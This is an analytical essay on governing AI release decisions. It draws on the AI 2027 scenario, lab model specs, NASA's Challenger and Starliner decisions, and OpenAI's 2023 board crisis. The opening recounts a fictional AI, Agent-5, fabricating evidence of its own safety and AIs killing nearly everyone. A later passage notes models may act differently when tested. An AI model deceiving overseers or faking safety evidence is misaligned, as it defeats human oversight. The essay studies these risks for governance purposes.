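The researchers have also deliberately trained other models to be misaligned, and found that the company's methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. As *AI 2027* acknowledges, this doesn't show that Agent-4 is misaligned. The probes also give false alarms, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every alarm about Agent-4 is false.

After a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. The worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

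In one ending of AI 2027, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. The members have the same evidence both times, but two of them vote differently. After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. The next model, Agent-5, then produces false evidence of its own safety, the committee gives it more autonomy, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030.

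If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share. It brings in several dozen outside experts, who question the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, which finally gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The committee could therefore make the better decision without proof, as long as it was willing to pause while other people looked for it. A judge limited to a single yes or no could not have ordered such a pause.

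The even split between the endings isn't evidence of how likely each vote would be. The writers chose the first ending because it seemed most plausible to them, then worked out the second by asking what would most likely keep humans in control. They say the second ending isn't a recommendation, although they think slowing down is the better choice.

The committee also decides much later than a Last Judge would. Yudkowsky's AI can't act until the judge approves it, whereas Agent-4 is already running OpenBrain's research and cybersecurity when the committee votes. Stopping it has an obvious downside and an uncertain benefit, which favors letting it continue. The voting rule can add to this bias. If one of the six members in the majority changed sides, the vote would be tied at 5–5. Agent-4 would then keep running if a majority were needed to stop it, but would be stopped if a majority were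 needed to continue.

In the slowdown ending, the committee later expands to five to ten technology executives and as many government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec. *AI 202X*, an online post, quotes a passage in which the members ask whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. Some of them have been fantasising about taking over the world. As a precaution, each member can read the others' conversations with the AIs, but the committee doesn't need anyone else's approval for what it writes into the Spec.

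### The laboratories' written standards

OpenAI has a document of this kind, the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a combination of background values and explicit rules, which the company has revised since 2024 as it learns from use and public feedback. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a major revision that emphasised customisation and the freedom to explore and debate ideas, within limits meant to prevent real harm. Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution for its Claude models. Because these documents are public, anyone can compare what a model does with what the company says it intended, but the companies still decide what goes into them.

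Both laboratories have also asked members of the public what such a document should contain. Anthropic did so in 2023 through an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people who could read English and lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 requests to an AI on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not read.

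The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed with them most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random choice would give 50%, so 80% is less impressive than it seems. The ranking model was also trained on human preference data, which OpenAI says probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings may sometimes have matched the participants' because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec required.

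OpenAI used two methods to turn the largest disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but reading responses by hand would be impractical with a million participants.

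Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or as impractical. They considered dangers that participants couldn't have seen in single conversations, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political manipulation. That is a sensible reason not to adopt every popular proposal. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also says that public input is less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that override the others.

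In Yudkowsky's terms, the survey recorded decisions, not volitions. The participants judged each subject separately. OpenAI's example is people judging erotica without considering children's safety. With more time and information, some participants would probably have ranked the answers differently. But nobody knows how to carry out Yudkowsky's extrapolation, and nobody could check the result against real people. OpenAI published its survey data, so other researchers can repeat the analysis and dispute it.

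### Whether the writers should also grade

Someone who both writes a standard and grades against it can make a failing model pass by changing the standard. In *AI 2027*, a change to the Spec is one of the quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. Even honest writers are unlikely to test for behaviour they never thought to forbid. In the survey, OpenAI wrote the Spec, chose the requests, built the ranking system and calculated the 80%.

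The standard reply is that outsiders may misread the document. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that a model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". If a model refuses to write an essay defending a massacre, one grader might count the refusal as a violation, while another might think that "generally" allows it. The writers know which interpretation they intended, and OpenAI's researchers could consult people who knew it during the internal review. But those people could not have checked the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the earlier stages required.

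This is a good reason for the writers to explain the document, but not for them to grade the model. If graders need to know the writers' private intentions, users can't tell from the published text what to expect either. A laboratory could instead publish its interpretation of the ambiguous rules before anyone sees the test results. Suppose the writers find 5 violations in 100 transcripts, and outside graders find the same 5 and another 7. Both groups could check the 7 disputed transcripts against the published interpretation. Without it, nobody could tell whether the outsiders had misread the rules or the writers had been lenient. If a rule is badly worded, the writers can change it for the next model, but the current model's grade should stand.

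## Engineers and managers in two NASA decisions

In two cases that investigators later examined, NASA had to decide whether people should fly in a spacecraft while engineers and managers were arguing about its safety. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board. In August 2024, it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the International Space Station without its two astronauts, who later came home in another spacecraft.

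### The night before Challenger's launch

Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, made the two solid-fuel boosters that helped lift the shuttle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments, a primary ring to hold back the hot gas and a secondary ring behind it. If both failed, the gas could destroy the shuttle.

A launch needed approval at four levels. Thiokol certified its boosters in writing. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, and other managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center then reviewed them. The last two levels were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who was in charge of space flight at NASA headquarters. Sah and Stiglitz would call this a hierarchy because each level could stop a launch. Each level above Thiokol knew mainly what the level below had passed on.

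The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) reconstructs the evening of 27 January from testimony, almost hour by hour. High winds had postponed the launch to the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues in Utah to involve Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

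Thiokol's engineers first raised the problem with Marshall by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood that they wanted a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, understood only that some questions needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

A larger conference call began at 8:45. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing a gap with it is like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the primary ring moved too slowly, gas would get past it, and by then the secondary ring might no longer seal either. After the 53°F launch he had found jet-black grease between the rings around almost a third of one joint, which meant gas had got through. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that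 the leak on the cold flight had been far worse. When NASA asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold rubber springs back.

Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at this point Thiokol's recommendation amounted to a veto.

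Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the caucus lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly showed the managers his photographs again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, and both stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Boisjoly remembered no engineer speaking in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend the launch. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst previous flight and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary one didn't.

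Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had already given his view and accepted that managers may overrule an engineer.

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But Lund recalled that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. So Thiokol's managers gave way partly because NASA's seemed sure, and NASA's went ahead because Thiokol had approved. Each side treated the other's confidence as evidence, much as the judge with one of three vetoes is tempted to do.

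About 15 minutes after the call ended, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea, but they didn't mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they learned of Thiokol's objections only after the accident. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known. Mulloy maintained that his level of management had resolved the matter and that no launch rule required him to report it. General Kutyna, a member of the Commission, told Mulloy that if he himself had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

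### Who had to prove what

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. On 27 January the engineers were instead trying to show that the boosters would fail. Lund told the Commission that they couldn't prove "absolutely that that motor wouldn't work", and that he did not notice until several days later that the roles had switched.

The data that evening were inconclusive, as Kilminster told NASA when he recommended the launch. Inconclusive data would have meant waiting if the contractor had to prove that the launch was safe, but they allowed it to go ahead because the objectors were expected to prove that it was unsafe. Nobody had proposed this change in the burden of proof or was responsible for noticing it.

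The same thing happened the next morning over the ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter (the part of the shuttle that carried the crew), couldn't predict where the ice would fly when the engines lit. One of its vice-presidents testified that he had told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich's own engineers had calculated that the ice would do no serious damage, and he didn't take Rockwell's statement as an objection. John Peller, Rockwell's head of engineering, admitted that he had never used the words "no-go". He had said he couldn't prove the launch was safe, and NASA normally asked Rockwell for that proof. Under the usual burden of proof, his statement was an objection to launching, but people waiting for proof of danger took it as mild concern. The Commission found that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and that the ice played no part in the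 accident, but it also criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that the launch was unsafe.

Mulloy reasonably objected to writing new launch rules the night before a flight. Every flight is new in some respect, so an engineer who could stop a launch merely by saying that conditions were unfamiliar could stop them all. But Boisjoly could explain how cold would weaken the seal, and he had photographs of a joint where gas had already got past one ring. The remedy was to wait for warmer weather.

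### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely they thought it was that a shuttle would be lost. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

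Twenty-four successful flights were too few to settle the disagreement, so Mulloy's appeal to the shuttle's record was weak evidence for the managers' figure. If the risk were 1 in 100,000 per flight, 24 successes in a row would be almost certain, but the chance of such a run would still be 79% at 1 in 100 (0.99^24) and 38% at 1 in 25.

Engineers did not all agree with one another either. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines, which Rocketdyne made, would cause a failure:

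| Who estimated | Chance of failure |
| --- | --- |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines best, and their estimates were about 33 times as optimistic as those of Marshall's engineers. They may have had good technical reasons, but the table doesn't support treating Challenger as a simple story of cautious engineers and reckless managers, because the estimates became more optimistic both with seniority and with closeness to the product.

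NASA had little interest in calculating such risks. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". The conference call might have gone differently if somebody had done a statistical analysis. Much of the argument about temperature compared two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F, and both had damage. To learn whether cold makes damage more likely, the engineers also needed to look at the temperatures of the flights without damage.

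Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, did this with data from 23 launches before the accident. They found strong statistical evidence that temperature mattered. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure of the joints was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off, and about 2% at 60°F. On these figures, launching in the cold added 11 percentage points of risk, so waiting for 60°F was the better choice unless the losses from the delay would have exceeded 11% of the value of the shuttle and seven lives.

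These estimates are rough because no shuttle had flown within 20 degrees of 31°F, so Dalal and colleagues had to extrapolate a long way. They also knew by then which part had failed. But the launch records existed on 27 January, and the people on the call already suspected that the cold was a danger. A rough calculation would have given Boisjoly some answer when NASA asked him for a number.

### How damage became normal

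By January 1986 NASA had been flying with damaged O-rings for some time. In July 1985, after hot gas got past the primary ring in one joint and eroded the secondary ring, Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Marshall's booster project had also stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer sent Aldrich the reports required for anomalies.

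Managers even counted the damage as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep, and in a test a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should carry easily, which means the design has failed even though the bridge still stands. The O-rings weren't designed to erode at all, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

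He found the same drift in the main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft engines, counted a cracked blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had failed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People observe something that the design doesn't allow for, find a reason to accept it once, and then treat the accepted level as normal when they judge the next case. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that this gradual acceptance, by people who were mostly following NASA's rules, explains the launch better than managerial wrongdoing does. The Commission instead put most of the blame on managers at Marshall and Thiokol. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says that the Commission's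 account dominated discussion of the accident.

Much of the Commission's own evidence supports Vaughan's account. Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint, no launch rule set a temperature for the joints, and Thiokol gave its final approval in writing with the right signature. Her account fits the evening of 27 January less well. Reversing the burden of proof departed from NASA's normal practice, and Aldrich testified that the programme's requirements clearly called for reporting critical problems to him. Perhaps Mulloy and Reinartz sincerely believed that the problem was no longer critical, as one would expect from normalisation. If so, replacing them with more honest managers would not have helped much.

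Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle. Foam from Columbia's fuel tank hit the wing during launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing its crew of seven. Foam had damaged shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that people throughout the organisation had tolerated the problem "without sufficient engineering justification", while the safety staff who should have objected stayed silent.

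The main organisational reform in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) was an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would own the technical requirements and decide on every waiver, but have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Board member Stephen Turcotte said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", according to Warwick, who covered the findings for FlightGlobal.

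Under this arrangement Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself, as he did six times. It might still not have stopped the launch, because there was no rule on joint temperature and so nobody needed a waiver. The authority would have had to write that rule earlier, when the first cold flight came back with blackened grease. The recommendation did not settle the matter permanently. According to NASA, its safety advisory panel still named technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges in its annual report for 2025.

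### Bringing Starliner home empty

Boeing built Starliner for NASA's Commercial Crew Program. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts to the space station, and SpaceX was already flying them in its Crew Dragon. Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024 for a test flight of 8 to 14 days. As it approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. The team recovered four of the thrusters, and Starliner docked.

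Engineers then spent weeks studying flight data and testing thrusters on the ground. Boeing said on 2 August that its "confidence remains high" in bringing the crew back on Starliner, according to *Boeing Space failures detailed in 311 page report*, an online post. On 24 August NASA decided against it. The capsule landed safely without its crew in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned on a Crew Dragon the following March.

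During the empty capsule's descent another thruster failed, which left a single thruster to control movement around one axis. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes NASA's investigators as writing that if that one had failed too, it "would have resulted in a loss of crew". The last thruster kept working, so the astronauts would presumably have survived the trip. That doesn't make NASA's decision to return the capsule empty wrong, because NASA had to choose in August, when it didn't understand the thrusters well and had a safer way to bring the crew home.

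The investigators interviewed 66 people, and NASA published their findings in February 2026. The agency's decision process looks much worse than the decision itself. Some staff felt, like Lund in 1986, that they had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe. Others thought that forceful people at Boeing and in NASA's programme were lobbying for Starliner instead of analysing the data, and one described disagreeing with them as "pushing a rock uphill". Several interviewees remembered yelling. Technical teams had too little time between meetings to examine the evidence. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the next one decided how the crew would return.

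The objectors still prevailed, probably in part because they didn't all work for the people they were trying to persuade. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program had signalled that they expected the astronauts to return on Starliner, but that other parts of NASA involved in the decision disagreed. In 1986 the dispute never got past Marshall. NASA's managers in 2024 also had weeks to decide while the crew was safe on the station, and they could choose another spacecraft without proving anyone wrong about Starliner.

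The safety panel thought NASA should have chosen its default course much earlier. NASA could have planned from the start to bring the crew home on another spacecraft unless engineers learned how to keep the failures from recurring. Instead, it set out to show that Starliner was safe enough, and many of the staff came to believe that their only task was to find a way to use it.

NASA had handled the decision to launch the crew worse. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that they might overheat. According to the space journalist Jeff Foust, NASA's administrator Jared Isaacman said when he presented the report that the reviews that followed often ended before the cause was found, with either a fix or a decision to accept the fault as unexplained. This was another case of normalisation of deviance, which NASA had already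 investigated twice.

The investigators named three root causes, all in how NASA and Boeing ran the programme. NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely at the start to learn enough about the spacecraft. Boeing had done too little systems engineering, so the thrusters operated outside the conditions they had been qualified for. And the programme accepted more risk because it wanted two working providers. The schedule added pressure, because for 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the launch was officially less than six months away. Isaacman blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

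Isaacman also held NASA's leaders responsible, up to the administrator at the time, Bill Nelson, for not stepping in when the meetings turned hostile, though this criticism is easier to make of a predecessor. The safety panel had commended NASA's handling of the flight in its report on 2024, as Tribou noted in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*, but later became critical. A good outcome may have made the process look better than it was, even to outside reviewers. Foust also reports that Isaacman admitted concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced NASA's initial decision not to classify the flight as a mishap. In June 2026, the capsule's next flight, without a crew, was still perhaps a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

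### From rockets to AI models

An AI laboratory can apply these cases by writing down, before there are test results to argue about, which side has to prove its case and what happens if neither side can. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the laboratory, which must argue that its model is safe. But Thiokol also had to certify its boosters in writing, and the burden still shifted to the objectors during one telephone call. A laboratory therefore also needs someone responsible for pointing out when a meeting has started asking the objectors for proof.

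The laboratory can also keep the technical recommendation separate from the business decision. Lund had a part in both, so Mason could ask him to think as a manager instead of an engineer. Thiokol sent NASA both answers in writing, but Kilminster signed only the second. If Lund's "no" had gone up the hierarchy with Kilminster's "yes", Aldrich would have seen both. A head of safety who reports to a chief executive with a release date to meet is in much the same position as Lund.

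Normalisation of deviance is a particular danger when testers compare each model with the last one. Suppose a laboratory accepts any new model that makes up to 1.5 times as many false reports as its predecessor. Starting from 2 in 100, the rate could reach 10 in 100 after four releases, though each increase would have looked small. A fixed limit would prevent this if the team that wants the release can't waive it.

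The evidence is much harder to get for AI. Feynman could start from nearly 2,900 rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. AI laboratories have no comparable record of catastrophic failures, and a new model may differ from the old one in ways that make the old record a poor guide. Boisjoly also knew the mechanism. Cold stiffens the rubber in an O-ring, and engineers can measure by how much. Nobody can explain in similar detail why a model is honest in one situation and not in another, and a model, unlike an O-ring, may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Testers also have no scale like temperature for measuring how much a customer's task differs from anything they have tried.

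Boisjoly failed to persuade his managers with photographs and a physical explanation. If objectors had to prove the danger, an AI developer with only five worrying transcripts would do worse. Requiring developers to prove safety instead might, with present methods, block every model, including the harmless ones. A laboratory would have to set a standard between these two and say in advance how much evidence is enough.

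Waiting is also less predictable for an AI laboratory. Thiokol's engineers needed a warmer day, whereas a laboratory that holds back a model may not know what would make it safe or how long that would take. But a laboratory deciding on a release often has an alternative, as NASA had the Crew Dragon, because customers can keep using the previous model while the testers work. It loses that option if it has already withdrawn the old model or promised customers the new one by a certain date.

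## OpenAI in 2023: a board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as they had the legal right to do. By 22 November he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model, but directors who can't enforce a dismissal will struggle to enforce any other decision a chief executive opposes, including a decision to hold a model back.

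### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 they were convinced they also needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They created one in 2019, and Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI between then and 2023.

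The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the whole organisation. Its duty was to the mission, and its independent directors held no shares. Investors in an ordinary company can replace directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors had no say in its governance, as Fortune (2023) explained. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that she had thought of OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors", Piedmont Exedra reported. On paper, the board could have stopped any training run or release, however much money that cost Microsoft.

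In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independent directors, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Helen Toner. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director without warning or a formal meeting. Dismissing Altman therefore took four votes, and because he and Brockman would hardly have voted for it, the other four effectively all had to agree. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing the dismissal for at least a year, but had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.

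The four could also have lost their chance to dismiss Altman. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, and at one point Sutskever himself supported asking her to leave. If she had left, Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote on the five-member board to choose her replacement. The blogger Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that Altman could have used that temporary majority to appoint one ally after another and keep control of the board permanently.

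### Disputes over release approvals

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, that a model's capabilities determined whether it needed a review, and that GPT-4 had been reviewed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, therefore had a part in approving OpenAI's models.

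Microsoft apparently didn't always wait for that approval. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB reviewed it, though she didn't think the model posed a huge risk. Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, but confirmed it after the investigation appeared.

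It is less clear what Altman did wrong. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. But Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft hadn't told OpenAI's leaders about the test at the time, so Altman may have had nothing to disclose at the meeting. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

A second dispute concerned which features of GPT-4 the DSB had approved. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the directors the DSB had approved three contested additions to the model. Hagey wrote that Toner asked for the documents and found that the DSB had approved only one.

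The third concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Futurism's *Under Oath* reported that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the DSB. Sutskever included this claim in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". But he testified that he had heard the story from Murati, had never asked the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the DSB had reviewed the model.

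David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Elon Musk's lawyers paid to testify, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and lied about it. He said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. This seems right, because a safe outcome would not give the board a reason to trust the next report from someone who had lied to it. But Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, so his answer doesn't help to establish what happened.

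Toner also testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). If so, they couldn't have stopped the launch, whatever their legal powers, because they didn't know about it beforehand.

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The law firm WilmerHale had earlier reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new directors. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board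 had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has not published the full report.

Toner agrees with part of this. She wrote after leaving the board that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Robison (2023) reported. But she testified that they had acted because of Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to oversight. Those are hard to separate from safety, because directors can't tell whether a model has passed its review if they can't rely on the chief executive's reports.

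Most of this testimony comes from Musk v. Altman, in which Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charity's mission and profiting from it. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's accusations were true, or whether Altman had misled the board. Musk promised to appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

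### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

The four directors signed the dismissal on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). In an announcement the next day, they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but they gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Altman testified that he had warned the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they had replied that it was too late to stop.

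Microsoft's first public response was a mild statement that it remained "committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). Over the weekend, though, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sided firmly with Altman.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended. On 19 November the directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing.

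By 20 November more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. Field puts the final count above 750, so Fortune's estimate of the staff was probably a little low. Nadella offered them all jobs under Altman at Microsoft. Murati signed first, although she had supplied many of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever signed too, and later testified that he had wanted to save the company from destruction.

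Altman returned two days later. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, joined him. The old board had failed to remove Altman as chief executive, but it did keep him and Brockman off the new board at first.

### Who could withhold what

The directors had the legal right to decide (formal authority) but turned out to lack the ability to make other people act on the decision (effective authority). Other groups had no vote but controlled things that OpenAI needed.

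| Group | Formal power over the dismissal | What it could withhold or offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | Could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote | Altman's position |
| Employees | None | Their labour |
| Microsoft | None | Money and computing power; jobs for everyone who left |
| Other investors | None | New money, including a planned purchase of employees' shares |

The employees' threat was the most urgent, because OpenAI could not have trained or run its models without them. People who resign in protest normally lose their income, but Microsoft's offer would have replaced most of it. Employees who expected their colleagues to leave also had little reason to stay.

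Employees had money at stake as well. According to press reports at the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee hoped to sell shares for $1 million and thought the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned but only 30% if he didn't. His return would be worth $600,000 to her on average, even if she thought the directors were right about him. Some of those who signed may have had other reasons. Sutskever testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his shares, and many employees probably admired Altman or feared for their work.

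The 700 signatures are weak evidence that the dismissal was a mistake. Nearly all the employees who signed lacked the directors' evidence, although the two who knew it best had helped to gather it. The employees could also see that their colleagues were signing, so their signatures added far less information than their number suggests.

Microsoft's offer also gave the board less reason to let OpenAI fail, which a nonprofit board can in principle do if that serves its mission better than continuing. If OpenAI had collapsed, many of its researchers would have continued similar work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who preferred no OpenAI to an unsafe one therefore had little to gain by holding out.

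Musk alleged in a court filing, reproduced by HackerNoon (2024), that Microsoft and Altman had used their positions to force out the board's majority. Microsoft's offer of jobs did put great pressure on the directors. But Microsoft also needed OpenAI's researchers, and Murati's messages suggest that it risked losing them. She urged Nadella to support the team publicly so that researchers wouldn't leave for Google DeepMind or Musk.

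Funders can put pressure on a decision about a model in the same way, though usually more slowly. If a board refuses a release, investors can respond by giving less money for the computing power that the next training run needs. They don't have to threaten this, because directors can predict it. Altman testified that by 2023 OpenAI clearly needed far more computing power, both for research and for the public's use of its models.

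Campbell agreed in court that commercial products required large amounts of computing power, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" of the nonprofit. A laboratory that stayed smaller would depend less on any one funder, but it might also have less influence over how others build the most powerful systems. That influence was part of the case for raising the money, and OpenAI had chosen to raise it years before the directors voted.

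### Whether a better-prepared board could have won

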